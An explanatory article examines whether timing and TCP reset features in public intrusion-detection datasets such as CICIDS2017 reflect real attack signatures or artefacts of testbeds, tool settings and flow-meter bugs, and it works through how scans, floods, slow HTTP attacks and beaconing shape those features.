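# Shortcut learning in intrusion-detection datasets: are timing and reset counts attack signatures or artefacts?

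## What is in an intrusion-detection dataset, and what counts as a shortcut?

A network intrusion detection system monitors traffic and raises an alarm when it detects signs of an attack. Early systems compared traffic with hand-written descriptions of known attacks. Researchers have since turned to machine learning. They give a classifier many labelled examples of malicious and harmless ("benign") traffic, and it learns a rule to tell them apart. Labelled examples from real networks are scarce because the traffic contains private data and is hard to label, even for experts. Most public datasets therefore come from a testbed, a laboratory network on which researchers run the attacks themselves, as Goldschmidt and Chudá found when they surveyed 89 public datasets in *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025).

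Classifiers often score above 99% on these datasets. They rely on features such as the time between packets, the length of a connection and the number of TCP resets (packets that refuse or break off a connection). An attack can produce distinctive values of all three, but so can a quirk of the testbed or an error in the software that turned the packets into a table.

Three datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity at the University of New Brunswick supply most of the evidence. *Toward Generating a New Intrusion Detection Dataset and Intrusion Traffic Characterization*, by Sharafaldin, Lashkari and Ghorbani, describes CICIDS2017, which was recorded over five days in July 2017 on a network of three servers and ten PCs. Software on the network imitated the habits of 25 users. The dataset has about 2.8 million rows in 15 classes, one benign and 14 malicious.

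CSE-CIC-IDS2018 repeats the design on Amazon's cloud, with 50 attacking machines against 420 PCs and 30 servers, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *CSE-CIC-IDS2018 on AWS* page. The fkie-cad catalogue entry *cse cic ids2018* lists the dataset among the field's primary benchmarks and notes that researchers have found errors in its attacks, features and labels.

CICIoT2023 is the newest of the three datasets. To create it, Neto, Dadkhah and colleagues (*CICIoT2023*, 2023) ran 33 attacks on a smart-home network of 105 devices, using Raspberry Pi computers as the attackers. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), which still relies on this dataset alone, counts 46,776,700 rows, of which only 2.3% are benign.

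### From packets to a labelled row

TCP, the protocol under most web and email traffic, opens a connection with a three-packet handshake. The client sends a SYN packet, the server replies with a SYN-ACK, and the client confirms with an ACK. Data then pass in both directions. In an orderly close, each side sends a FIN packet to signal that it has finished sending. Either side can instead send a reset (RST), which ends the connection at once. A machine normally also answers with a reset when a SYN arrives at a port where no program is listening.

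A recording device on the testbed copies the packets into a capture file, and a program called a flow meter sorts them into flows. The Institute used its own flow meter, CICFlowMeter, for the 2017 and 2018 datasets. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen read its source code and report in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* that it assigns packets to the same flow if they share five values (two addresses, two port numbers and the protocol) and fall within a time limit, which was 120 seconds in CICIDS2017. The first packet determines which direction counts as forward. For each flow, the program writes a row of more than 80 numbers, called the feature vector. These include the number of packets and bytes in each direction; the flow's duration; the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of the time gaps between packets; and a count of each TCP flag, including the reset flag.

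The researchers labelled the rows in CICIDS2017 using their own timetable of attacks. The Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *Intrusion detection evaluation dataset (CIC-IDS2017)* page lists the Slowloris attack as running from 9:47 to 10:10 on the morning of 5 July 2017, from one attacking machine to one web server. Flows between those two addresses in that window are labelled "DoS slowloris", whatever they contain.

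Researchers then train a classifier on the table, often a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote on the class of each row. Engelen and colleagues advise deleting the addresses, source port and timestamp before training, since a model could otherwise memorise who attacked and when. Duration, gaps and reset counts stay in the table.

### How duration and inter-arrival time depend on each other

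Suppose a flow contains $n$ packets, at times $t_1 \le t_2 \le \dots \le t_n$. Its duration is $D = t_n - t_1$. Its inter-arrival times (IATs) are the $n-1$ gaps $t_{i+1} - t_i$. When one adds the gaps up, every time except the first and the last cancels out, so

$$\text{mean IAT} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(t_{i+1}-t_i) = \frac{t_n - t_1}{n-1} = \frac{D}{n-1}.$$

Take a connection of five packets, in which a client sends one request and the server, after a pause, breaks off:

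| Packet | Time (s) | Gap since the previous packet (s) |
|---|---|---|
| SYN | 0.00 | – |
| SYN-ACK | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ACK | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Request | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| RST | 2.00 | 1.90 |

The duration is 2.00 seconds and the mean IAT is 2.00 / 4 = 0.50 seconds. The smallest gap is 0.02 seconds, the largest is 1.90 seconds, and the reset count is 1. If the server waits until the tenth second to send the reset, that one delay changes four features. The duration rises to 10.00 seconds, the mean IAT to 2.50 and the largest gap to 9.90, while the packet rate falls from 2.5 packets a second to 0.5.

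The timing columns therefore do not amount to separate pieces of evidence. When Sharafaldin and colleagues picked the four best features for detecting Slowloris, they got flow duration, the minimum and mean forward IAT, and the mean backward IAT. And a researcher who deletes the mean IAT of the whole flow has deleted very little, because duration and packet count together still determine it. (CICIoT2023 is different. Its rows average fixed-size windows of packets, so the identity need not hold between its columns.)

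### What the scores measure

Recall is the share of the rows in a class that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its alarms for that class that are right. With true positives $TP$, false positives $FP$ and false negatives $FN$,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

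F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the classes, so a class with a thousand rows counts as much as one with ten million.

That makes a large difference on CICIoT2023. Neto and colleagues trained a random forest to sort rows into eight classes, benign and seven families of attack, and it reached an accuracy of 0.994. Their test set contained 5,433 rows of web attacks, and the forest found 230 of them, a recall of 0.04. It had predicted "web" 286 times, so its precision was 0.80 and its F1 for the class 0.08. Web attacks made up about one test row in 1,900, whereas distributed floods (DDoS), which the forest classified almost perfectly, made up nearly three quarters. Hence the high accuracy, next to a macro-F1 of 0.72. (The paper's summary gives the average recall as 0.91 and the average precision as 0.71. Its confusion matrix yields roughly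 the reverse, so the two labels seem to have changed places.)

For CICIDS2017, Sharafaldin and colleagues reported averages weighted by class size, so a failure on a small class barely changes them.

### The idea of a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from work on neural networks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token in the picture, and combined that with each hospital's rate of pneumonia. Security researchers usually call this a spurious correlation. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring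 and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an artefact, unrelated to the security problem, that happens to separate the classes, and reports it in 20% of 30 papers from leading conferences. Its example is an intrusion detector trained on attacks that mostly come from one region of the network, which may learn a range of addresses and nothing about attacks. The paper adds that a correlation that is spurious for one purpose can be a valid signal for another, so researchers should state beforehand what the detector is for.

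Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, apply the definition to encrypted traffic, where a classifier can use only headers, timing and similar external features. They count a timing signal as a shortcut when it matches the labels because of how the data was captured or because of protocol quirks. They sort suspect packet fields into three groups: identifiers that leak the label, absolute values specific to a host or session, and low-level fields that vary with the environment. This grouping works for addresses and checksums, which have no plausible link to the class, but it is less helpful for mean IAT or reset count. An attack, a testbed and a software error can all affect those two features, so one has to ask what caused the pattern.

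### Three causes of a pattern

A timing or reset pattern may come from the attack itself. Slowhttptest, a denial-of-service tool, occupies a web server by sending fragments of a request with long gaps between them, and Engelen and colleagues remark that a human operator would look for these gaps too. The clearest example for resets is the RST-FIN flood in CICIoT2023, which raises the reset count by flooding its target with packets that carry the RST and FIN flags. Such patterns are attack signatures, and they should recur on any network where someone uses the same method.

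A pattern may also be real and yet belong to one testbed or one setting of a tool. In CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the researchers requested screenshots from infected machines every 400 seconds. That interval was present in the traffic, but another botnet operator would choose a different one. Whether it appears as an inter-arrival time also depends on the flow meter's time limit. Under a 600-second limit, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity mentions as an example, the interval can fall inside one flow, but a 120-second limit would cut the flow first. In CICIDS2017, infected machines tried to connect to their controller, which rejected two attempts out of three. These rejections produced resets, and Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by their presence. A botnet with a working controller would not show these resets.

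Finally, measurement or labelling can create a pattern. The version of CICFlowMeter used for CICIDS2017 closed a flow at the first FIN, so the last packets of an ordinary connection became a second row, with a duration and IATs that describe no complete connection. Labelling can also change what resets appear to indicate. Engelen and colleagues repaired the flows, relabelled the rejected botnet connections as attempts, and counted attempts as benign in their tests. The *absence* of resets then became an important sign of botnet traffic, although the captured packets had not changed. Much of this reversal probably comes from the relabelling, which moved the rejected connections and their resets from the botnet class to the benign one.

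Artefacts can come from a testbed or tool setting, or from measurement or labelling, and the two kinds need different remedies. Researchers can correct the effects of a faulty flow meter or a bad label by reprocessing the original captures, as Engelen and colleagues did. But reprocessing can't show what the botnet's traffic would have looked like if its controller had answered.

### Why a high test score cannot tell them apart

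Most researchers test a classifier on a random split. They shuffle the rows, train on most of them and test on the rest; Neto and colleagues used 80% and 20%, Engelen and colleagues 75% and 25%. Let $e$ stand for everything particular to one collection: its machines, tool settings, timetable, flow meter and labelling rule. For a classifier $f$, with features $X$ and label $Y$, a random split estimates

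$$P\big(f(X) \neq Y \mid e\big),$$

the share of rows that $f$ gets wrong under those conditions. The pauses of Slowhttptest occur in both parts of a split dataset, and so do rejected botnet connections and leftover packets from a badly closed flow. Any of them can lower the error. The estimate contains no information about a different set of conditions $e'$, and it is only there that a signature and an artefact come apart. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point in general terms: as long as the test data come from the same distribution as the training data, one cannot tell the intended rule from a shortcut.

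In CICIDS2017, Engelen and colleagues removed the Slowhttptest connections in which the attacker had sent no data. Together with their other repairs, this cut the class from 5,499 flows to 1,742. The random forest's F1 score barely changed, from 0.98 to 0.99, but when they examined which features the model used, they found that it had begun to rely on inter-arrival time (IAT), as one would expect from the attack's method.

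Even when we know which feature a detector uses, a high score can leave open why that feature works. Arp and colleagues used a capture of the Mirai botnet spreading on a small network to compare Kitsune, a neural detector that computes 115 features for every packet, with a rule that looked only at the number of packets in a ten-second window. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the simple rule caught 99.6% of the malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%. Packet rate is close to the inverse of mean IAT, so the rule was in effect a one-feature timing detector. Mirai does send packets quickly, but in this capture all benign activity also appears to stop when the attack begins, after 74 minutes, which is hard to explain on a network with three PCs and nine other devices. The 99.6% could therefore reflect a real attack signature, a fault in how the capture was put together, or some of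 each.

Testing on another network helps, but a failure there is harder to interpret than the definition of a shortcut suggests. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that the same attack, run with the same parameters, will probably produce different traffic on a different network. A classifier that has learned "long gaps" as a threshold at 1.9 seconds may miss a real Slowhttptest attack elsewhere because the server there responds at a different pace.

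## Which attacks really change timing, duration and reset counts?

We can work out which patterns an attack needs before looking at any dataset, using the rules of TCP and what the attacker must do to succeed. A pattern is not essential if the attacker could change it and still get the same result. For example, slowhttptest has to pause between the fragments it sends, but the pause need not last 1.9 seconds. A pattern like this reflects a choice, often just a tool's default setting, so there is little reason to expect it on another network.

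### When TCP sends a reset

The Internet Engineering Task Force's current standard, *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, published in August 2022, defines when a machine sends a reset. A machine sends one in answer to any packet for a connection that does not exist, unless that packet is itself a reset. This is why a closed port answers a SYN with a reset, and why a machine that receives a SYN-ACK without having sent a SYN does the same. On an established connection, a machine answers a packet whose sequence number is outside the expected range with an empty acknowledgement rather than a reset, and the connection continues.

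Programs can also cause resets by aborting a connection, which they may do at any time. If a program closes a connection before reading all the data it has received, its machine should send a reset to show that data was lost.

None of these conditions depends on intent. A refused connection normally contains one reset. A connection can contain several if one side discards it while the other side's packets are still in transit, because each late packet triggers its own reset.

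### Port scans

A port scan sends a SYN to each of a machine's ports to find out which ones accept connections. A closed port answers with a reset. The flow then has two packets, so its duration and the only gap between its packets both equal the time the target takes to reply. The reset count is 1. The attacker can't avoid that reset, because it is how the attacker learns that the port is closed.

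An open port answers a SYN with a SYN-ACK. Some scanners send SYN packets without involving the operating system, which then receives a SYN-ACK for a connection it has no record of. It should respond with a reset, but that does not always happen. In September 2024 Cloudflare, whose servers handle traffic for many websites, described a daily 18-hour period in which more than 10% of connections from British clients stopped after the first SYN. Almost all of these came from a scanner running a program called ZMap, and they timed out without a reset. A firewall on the scanning side that blocks outgoing resets would explain this.

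If a firewall in front of the target drops the SYN, there is no reply at all and no reset. A natural experiment from 2003 shows how much depends on this. Arlitt and Williamson (2004), in *An Analysis of TCP Reset Behaviour on the Internet*, recorded a year of traffic between the University of Calgary and the commercial internet. A campus service had moved to a new server, but many outside clients kept calling the old address, where the port was now closed. From October until 19 December, refusals made up about 40% of all TCP connections on the link. Then staff configured a router to drop those SYNs before they reached the old server. Refusals fell sharply and unanswered SYNs rose to match, although the clients were still doing exactly what they had done before. A scan of that port would have lost its resets in the same way. (The clients were harmless, so the episode also shows how a misconfigured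 address can look like a scan.)

### Slow HTTP attacks

A web server can keep only so many connections open. In a slow HTTP attack, the attacker opens a large number of them and sends just enough on each to keep the server waiting. With $C$ connections and one fragment per connection every $g$ seconds, the attacker has to send

$$\frac{C}{g} \text{ packets per second}, \qquad g < T,$$

where $T$ is the silence the server tolerates before it gives up. If $T$ is 60 seconds, an attacker can hold 1,000 connections with 20 packets a second by pausing for 50 seconds. Pauses of 5 seconds would work as well, but would take 200 packets a second.

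The attack's aim therefore requires long connections. Long gaps are less strictly required. They reduce the resources the attack needs, but the attacker chooses their length, up to the server's time limit. Engelen and colleagues' random forest came to rely on these gaps once the empty connections were gone.

A slow denial-of-service attack needs no resets, but when it works it leaves failed connections behind, because a full server can't accept new ones. Engelen and colleagues give this explanation for the many failed connections in both slow attacks in CICIDS2017. In *Early-Stage Anomaly Detection*, Pekar and Jozsa (2024) used a different flow meter to rebuild the flows of 5 July 2017, the day of the denial-of-service attacks. About half of the Slowhttptest flows (3,088 of 6,098) and about a quarter of the Slowloris flows (1,805 of 6,997) carried no data.

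Some of these empty flows may also have long gaps because TCP repeats an unanswered SYN and lengthens the wait each time. If the first wait is one second and each wait doubles, the gaps are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds. The standard requires a system to be able to keep trying for at least three minutes, though the program may give up sooner. A large maximum IAT can therefore come from the attacker's pauses or from the retry timer of the attacker's operating system. The retry timer would produce such gaps just as readily when an ordinary visitor tries to reach a dead server.

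Pekar and Jozsa also found many flows with a gap just under 60 seconds, the longest silence their flow meter allowed within a flow. An attacker who sends a packet shortly before a timeout would produce such gaps, but they suggest that the meter may instead have joined separate exchanges into one flow.

Their reset counts are more striking. On that day, 38,559 attack flows (21%) had more than two resets, compared with 2,273 benign flows (0.7%). If a rule had raised an alarm at the third reset, 94% of its alarms would have been correct. Yet none of that day's attacks works by sending resets. Pekar and Jozsa suggest that the resets came from overloaded servers breaking off connections, but they did not test this.

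If they are right, the resets are a consequence of the attack's success. The resets would not appear in the attack's first moments or against a server with capacity to spare, and they would appear when a crowd of genuine visitors overloads a site. Pekar and Jozsa treat them as aftermath and changed their flow rules to exclude them. That suits a detector meant to warn before the server fails, but the same resets would be useful to a detector that only has to notice an outage.

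### Floods

In a flood, the attacker tries to exhaust a server or its network link with a high volume of traffic, so packets arrive at the target with short gaps between them. Whether these short gaps also appear within a single flow depends on how the flow meter divides the packets into flows.

Suppose an attacker sends 10,000 SYN packets a second for ten seconds. If they all come from one address and one port, they form a single flow of 100,000 packets (leaving replies aside), with a duration of ten seconds and a mean IAT of 0.1 milliseconds. If the attacker varies the source address or port with every packet, the same traffic becomes 100,000 flows. When the server is too busy to reply, each flow has one packet. Then $D = 0$ and $n - 1 = 0$, so the mean IAT is 0/0 and the flow meter has to fill the column with a placeholder. The attack is still visible in the number of new flows per second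 towards one target, but no single row contains that number.

If the server replies, it sends a SYN-ACK and resends it when no acknowledgement arrives. The gaps between packets in each flow then depend on the server's response time and retry timer, and would be much the same if the flood were ten times slower.

In a SYN flood with forged source addresses, the number of resets depends on whether those addresses belong to live machines. A live machine that receives an unsolicited SYN-ACK should answer with a reset, which becomes part of the flow, but an unused address sends no reply. In CICIoT2023's RST-FIN flood, the attacker sets the reset flag in the packets. Every reset in the exchange comes from the attacker, because TCP forbids answering a reset with a reset. UDP and ICMP floods contain no resets because only TCP has the flag.

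An attacker can also flood a web server with complete connections and real requests that each resemble a page visit. As the server slows down, it takes longer to reply, so this high-volume attack can increase the time between packets (IAT) in its flows.

DoS Hulk, a tool of this type, also shows how much a default can affect duration. According to Engelen and colleagues, the attack is meant to keep each server connection open for 110 to 120 seconds. The implementation used for CICIDS2017 sends a header asking the server to close the connection instead of keeping it open, so the server sends a FIN with its response. Engelen and colleagues think this makes the attack ineffective. A classifier that learns from this dataset that Hulk connections are short has learned the effect of that incorrect header.

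### Password guessing

Guessing passwords takes many attempts, but the tool determines how they are spread over connections, and this doesn't change what the attacker learns. If each guess takes half a second, 1,000 guesses make 1,000 half-second flows when the tool opens a new connection for each one. The same guesses make a single flow of more than eight minutes if the tool uses one connection for all of them, the server allows it and the flow meter does not split the flow.

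The web password-guessing attack in CICIDS2017 was close to the second pattern. Engelen and colleagues found that a few flows contained many guesses each, while the large majority contained no data from the attacker. After they removed the empty flows, 151 of 1,365 remained. The server also affects timing, since many login services wait after a wrong password, and that wait becomes the largest gap between packets. Resets depend mostly on how the tool closes the connection. A tool that reads the refusal and closes properly sends a FIN, whereas one that closes with part of the reply unread may cause a reset. Password guessing requires only repeated attempts, and a table with one row per connection can easily hide that repetition.

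### Botnet beaconing

Machines in a botnet, a group of infected computers under one controller, often contact the controller at regular intervals to ask for instructions, which is called beaconing. Suppose an infected PC opens a connection every 60 seconds, exchanges six packets in 0.3 seconds and closes it properly. Each flow has a duration of 0.3 seconds, a mean IAT of 0.06 seconds and no resets, like a small web request.

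The 60-second interval is the obvious clue, but it doesn't appear in any of these rows. Each new connection normally uses a new source port and so becomes a new flow, which means the interval falls between flows. Recovering it requires grouping the flows by their pair of addresses and subtracting successive start times, which a classifier that receives one row at a time can't do. Deleting addresses and timestamps, as researchers sensibly do, also removes the data needed to calculate the interval.

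When malware keeps a single connection open, its beacon interval does appear as an IAT, provided the flow meter's time limit is longer than that interval. Resets occur only if something goes wrong, such as the controller refusing connections, as in CICIDS2017. Beacons hidden in DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address, usually travel over UDP, which has no resets.

### Resets in ordinary traffic

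Resets are common on working networks. Arlitt and Williamson counted 7.9 billion TCP connections between October 2003 and September 2004, and found that 15–25% had at least one reset. Only about 40% opened and closed normally. Scans and a service that had moved explain part of this, but even among web connections, where these two causes mattered less, clients reset about 22% and servers about 3%.

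Much of that was due to the browser. On the university's own web server, Internet Explorer 6 on Windows XP reset 60% of its connections, while crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for search engines, reset 1.4%. Those browsers are obsolete, but Cloudflare saw a similar contrast in 2024. Connections from Google's network, nearly all of them automated, had fewer resets after the first exchange of data than connections from home users, possibly because people close browser tabs and crawlers don't. Testbeds that use scripts to simulate users may therefore contain too few resets in their benign traffic.

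For recent traffic as a whole, Cloudflare reports that about 20% of new TCP connections to its servers end in a reset or a timeout within the first ten packets from the client. This isn't directly comparable with the older figure, because Cloudflare includes timeouts and leaves out resets that its own servers send and any that come after the tenth packet. It also samples connections only after its defences have removed much of the attack traffic, though scans get through. The figure still supports the looser conclusion that abrupt endings are routine.

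The share of benign connections that contain a reset strongly affects a detector's precision. Suppose that 10 connections in 1,000 are probes of closed ports, each with a reset, and that 20% of the other 990 also contain one. A detector that flags every connection with a reset would raise 208 alarms, 10 of them correct, for a precision of about 5%. On a testbed where only 1% of benign connections contain a reset, the same rule would have a precision of about 50% against the same scan.

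Devices between the client and server also send resets. *Global, Passive Detection of Connection Tampering*, by Sundara Raman, Merino and colleagues, describes how a firewall can block a website by forging resets to both sides, so that the client appears to the server to have closed the connection. Other firewalls drop the packets, so the server stops receiving them from the client. Cloudflare's *Fresh insights from old data* (2025) lists schools, companies, mobile operators and states among those who interrupt connections. Some devices have reset connections by mistake. Floyd (2002), in *Inappropriate TCP Resets Considered Harmful*, objected to firewalls that reset a connection because its SYN had certain reserved flags set.

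The machine that receives a reset cannot determine which of these happened. In a working draft, *TCP RST Diagnostic Payload*, Boucadair, Reddy and Xing (2026) propose that each reset carry a code for its cause. Their initial list has 17 entries, including exhausted resources, timeouts and interference by a device on the path. Until something like that is in use, the best clue is the reset's position in the connection. A reset straight after the SYN suggests a refusal. Sundara Raman and colleagues argue that one straight after the client's first data suggests a firewall, because few clients send a request and immediately disconnect. A reset count omits both the position and the sender of each reset.

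### Long gaps and long connections in ordinary traffic

Idle web connections can look much like slow attacks in the timing columns. Arlitt and Williamson sent one request to each of several web servers and then waited. Apache closed the connection after 5 seconds and Zeus after 10, both with a FIN. Microsoft's server waited about a minute and sent a reset, and Sun's took one to two minutes. The client behaved the same way each time, so the duration and the largest gap depended on the server software. Internet Explorer also reset idle connections after 60 seconds, so someone who read a page for a minute could produce a flow with one request, a gap of nearly 60 seconds and a reset. Unlike a slow attack, this flow would contain a complete request that the server had answered, but the timing columns don't show either fact.

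Devices that let many machines share one internet address can do the same, since they may send a reset when their record of an idle connection expires, as Boucadair and colleagues note. TCP's own keep-alive packets are a less likely source of regular gaps. The IETF standard has them off by default, with a default interval of two hours or more, far longer than the time limits of the flow meters discussed so far. Regular traffic on a quiet connection usually comes from an application, such as a chat program that checks every 30 seconds whether its server is still there.

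Distance and congestion lengthen both the gaps between packets and the duration of a flow. Each time one side waits for the other, the gap includes a full round trip, which may take 1 millisecond on a laboratory network and 200 milliseconds across an ocean. When packets are lost, the sender also waits before retrying, and the wait grows with each failure. If a testbed places its attackers far from the victim and its ordinary users nearby, inter-arrival time (IAT) will separate the two groups whatever the attackers do.

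The table sets out the predictions for a single flow. A tool setting is anything the attacker could change without defeating the attack.

| Attack | IAT and duration | Resets | Condition | Tool setting | Benign look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan, closed port | Both equal one reply time | One, from the target | No firewall drops the SYN or the reply | Pace and order of probes | Client calling a service that has moved |
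| Port scan, firewalled port | One packet and no IAT, or growing gaps if the scanner retries | None | The firewall drops SYNs silently | Number of retries | Client calling a server that is offline |
| Slow HTTP attack | Long duration, usually with large gaps | None needed; some may follow if the server fails | Gaps stay below the server's limit, and the flow meter does not cut the connection | Exact gap; number of connections | Idle browser connection; congested path |
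| Flood from one address and port | Very short gaps; duration as long as the flood | Depends on the packets sent and the port's state | All packets share one flow | Packet rate | Large download |
| SYN flood from many addresses or ports | No IAT, or the server's reply and retry times | One if a live machine owns the forged address | Each packet starts a new flow | Choice of forged addresses | Many clients trying to reach an overloaded server |
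| RST-FIN flood | As for other floods, depending on the grouping | One in every attack packet | None for the flag itself; high counts need many packets in one flow | Source ports; packet rate | Late packets after an aborted connection, in small numbers |
| HTTP flood | Like a page visit, with longer gaps as the server slows | None needed; some may follow overload | The server is near its capacity | Whether connections stay open | Rush of genuine visitors |
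| Password guessing | Many short flows or a few long ones | None needed | Server's delay and limit on attempts | Guesses per connection; way of closing | Mail program with an outdated password |
| Beaconing, new connection each time | Short and ordinary; the interval lies between flows | None unless the controller refuses | Each contact uses a new port | Interval | Program checking for updates |
| Beaconing, one open connection | Long duration; gaps equal to the interval | None needed | Flow meter's limit exceeds the interval | Interval | Chat program checking its server |

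## How can the software that records flows distort these features?

The predictions so far depend on each row describing one connection. Many rows in CICIDS2017 do not, because of how CICFlowMeter detects the end of a flow. The program closed a TCP flow too early, at the first FIN, and kept a flow open after a reset. Engelen and colleagues found both mistakes in its source code.

### Where a flow ends

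Suppose a client asks for a web page. The server sends the page and its FIN in one packet. The client acknowledges the packet, sends nothing for about four seconds and then resets the connection.

| Packet | Time (s) |
|---|---|
| SYN | 0.00 |
| SYN-ACK | 0.02 |
| ACK | 0.04 |
| Request | 0.06 |
| Page, with the server's FIN | 0.50 |
| ACK | 0.52 |
| RST | 4.50 |

The faulty rule puts the first five packets in one row and the last two in another. The corrected rule keeps all seven together until the reset.

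| Row | Packets | Duration (s) | Mean IAT (s) | Largest gap (s) | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty rule, main part | 5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Faulty rule, leftover part | 2 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 3.98 | 1 |
| Corrected rule | 7 | 4.50 | 0.75 | 3.98 | 1 |

The main part has lost its long gap, and the reset has moved to a row that contains no request. Engelen and colleagues call the leftovers "TCP appendices", which made up 25.9% of CICIDS2017 and mostly consisted of just an ACK and a FIN. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues (2022) point out in *Network Intrusion Detection* that an orderly close can produce three rows, because the last ACK arrives after the second FIN has closed the second row. They also found that some leftover rows were labelled as attacks and others as benign, although their packets look much the same.

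If the software keeps a flow open after a reset and the client reuses the port, it can record packets from two connections in one row. In the example, the leftover row is still open at 4.50 seconds. If the client makes an identical visit from the same port a minute later, the program adds the new packets to that row until the next FIN. The row then has seven packets, a duration of 64.48 seconds, a mean IAT of 10.75 seconds and a largest gap of 60 seconds. It contains the end of one page visit and most of the next, but its timing values look like those of a slow HTTP attack.

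Every flow meter needs some time limit, so the 120-second limit isn't a mistake in the same sense, and Engelen and colleagues left it unchanged. But it restricts what the timing columns can show. Suppose an attacker holds a connection open for ten minutes by sending a packet every 50 seconds. Ignoring the server's replies, the limit splits the connection into rows of three packets, each with a duration of 100 seconds. If the attacker waits 130 seconds between packets instead, each packet gets its own row and no row records the pause.

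Heartbleed, an attack that reads a server's memory, is a small class in CICIDS2017, with 11 rows. Pekar and Jozsa found that the traffic looks like one long attack that the time limit on flows had cut into pieces. Randomly splitting those rows can put pieces of the same attack into both the training set and the test set.

### What the repair changed

Engelen and colleagues corrected the two closing rules and recomputed the flows from the original captures. The counts below were made before they relabelled any failed attacks, so the differences come from the flow meter.

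| Class | Original rows | After the repair | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,271,326 | 1,823,964 | −20% |
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | −31% |
| DDoS | 128,022 | 95,123 | −26% |
| DoS GoldenEye | 10,293 | 7,647 | −26% |
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,984 | −50% |
| SSH password guessing | 5,898 | 2,988 | −49% |
| Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | −7% |
| Slowloris | 5,791 | 5,707 | −1% |
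| Port scan | 158,842 | 159,023 | +0.1% |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | +13% |

The two password attacks lost half their rows, as expected if nearly every connection closed in an orderly way and left one appendix. Port scans had almost no appendices, since a probe of a closed port ends in a reset. The small increases occurred because a reset now separates one connection from the next, and because the repair removed a fault that sometimes swapped a flow's source and destination after an appendix had timed out. The labelling rule depended on direction, so this fault had caused some attack flows to be labelled benign.

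A quarter of the dataset's rows were appendices rather than complete flows. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest told the two apart mainly by the SYN count and the mean length of the packets coming back. Both should be zero in an appendix, which starts after the handshake and usually carries no data. To tell which attack an appendix came from, the forest used four other features: the number of forward packets, the length of their headers, the smallest forward segment size and the initial window size (how much data the sender is prepared to receive). Engelen and colleagues trace the differences in these four features to the particular attack tools. The differences are unrelated to flooding a server or guessing a password. The appendices also distorted timing and reset counts, but these were not among the features the forest was found to use to recognise them.

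After the repair, the forest did slightly worse on some classes, with F1 falling from 0.60 to 0.53 for botnet traffic and from 0.99 to 0.97 for port scans. Engelen and colleagues conclude that appendices had been easier to classify than real attack flows. This is plausible for a class with many appendices, but port scans had very few, so their decline probably has another cause.

### Faults in single columns

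Some errors affected only individual columns. Engelen and colleagues mention in the notes to their corrected program that the columns for a flow's active and idle times had encoded an absolute timestamp. The attacks in CICIDS2017 followed a schedule, so a classifier could use these columns to infer when an attack took place even if its developer had deleted the timestamp column.

Rosay and colleagues counted 34 miscalculated features in the published files. In the March 2021 version of the program, they found that the counters for SYN and PSH (a flag that marks data for prompt delivery) were swapped, as were those for FIN and URG (a flag for urgent data). If Engelen and colleagues' copy had the same fault, the "SYN count" they used to identify appendices was really a PSH count. Their method would still have worked, because an appendix normally contains neither flag, but such errors can mislead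 anyone who interprets a feature by its name.

According to Rosay and colleagues, the version of the code that produced the published files is not available, so nobody outside the Institute can settle such questions by reading it. They found traces of the same faults in all five of the Institute's datasets that used CICFlowMeter, including CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Pinto, Amorim and colleagues (2025) note in *A Novel Approach to Network Traffic Analysis* that other researchers have continued to use the program for new datasets.

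### Resets that survived the repair

The corrected flows have a new oddity. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (Pekar and Jozsa, 2024) compared five versions of CICIDS2017: the original, the release by Engelen and colleagues, a further correction by Lanvin and colleagues, and two that Pekar and Jozsa computed with NFStream, a different flow meter. One of the NFStream versions closes a flow at the first FIN or reset, as commercial meters commonly do, and the other ignores both flags. The table gives the number of flows with more than two resets in each version.

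| Version | Wednesday, attack | Wednesday, benign | Other four days, attack | Other four days, benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engelen and colleagues | 38,267 | 2,512 | 22 | 18,744 |
| Lanvin and colleagues | 38,268 | 2,309 | 22 | 17,881 |
| NFStream, flags disregarded | 38,452 | 2,380 | 26 | 19,625 |
| NFStream, closing at first flag | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five versions describe the same week of traffic. The last row has zeros because a flow that closes at its first reset can't contain a second. The zeros in the original are harder to explain. Pekar and Jozsa assume that the old program closed flows at a reset, but Engelen and colleagues and Rosay and colleagues both found from the code that it didn't. The older, unavailable version of the program may have recorded only whether a flow had a reset, not how many.

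In the two corrected releases, some flows have more than 100 FINs or resets. Pekar and Jozsa traced this to the repaired program. When it detects a reset, or a FIN from each side and an ACK, it marks the flow as finished but doesn't remove it, and keeps adding packets to the row until the time limit expires or a new SYN arrives.

The previous section's count of 38,559 attack flows and 2,273 benign ones comes from NFStream with the flags ignored. The table's two figures also add up to 40,832, so the counts aren't independent. They differ by 107 flows that moved from attack to benign, probably because the later labelling treats flows without data as benign.

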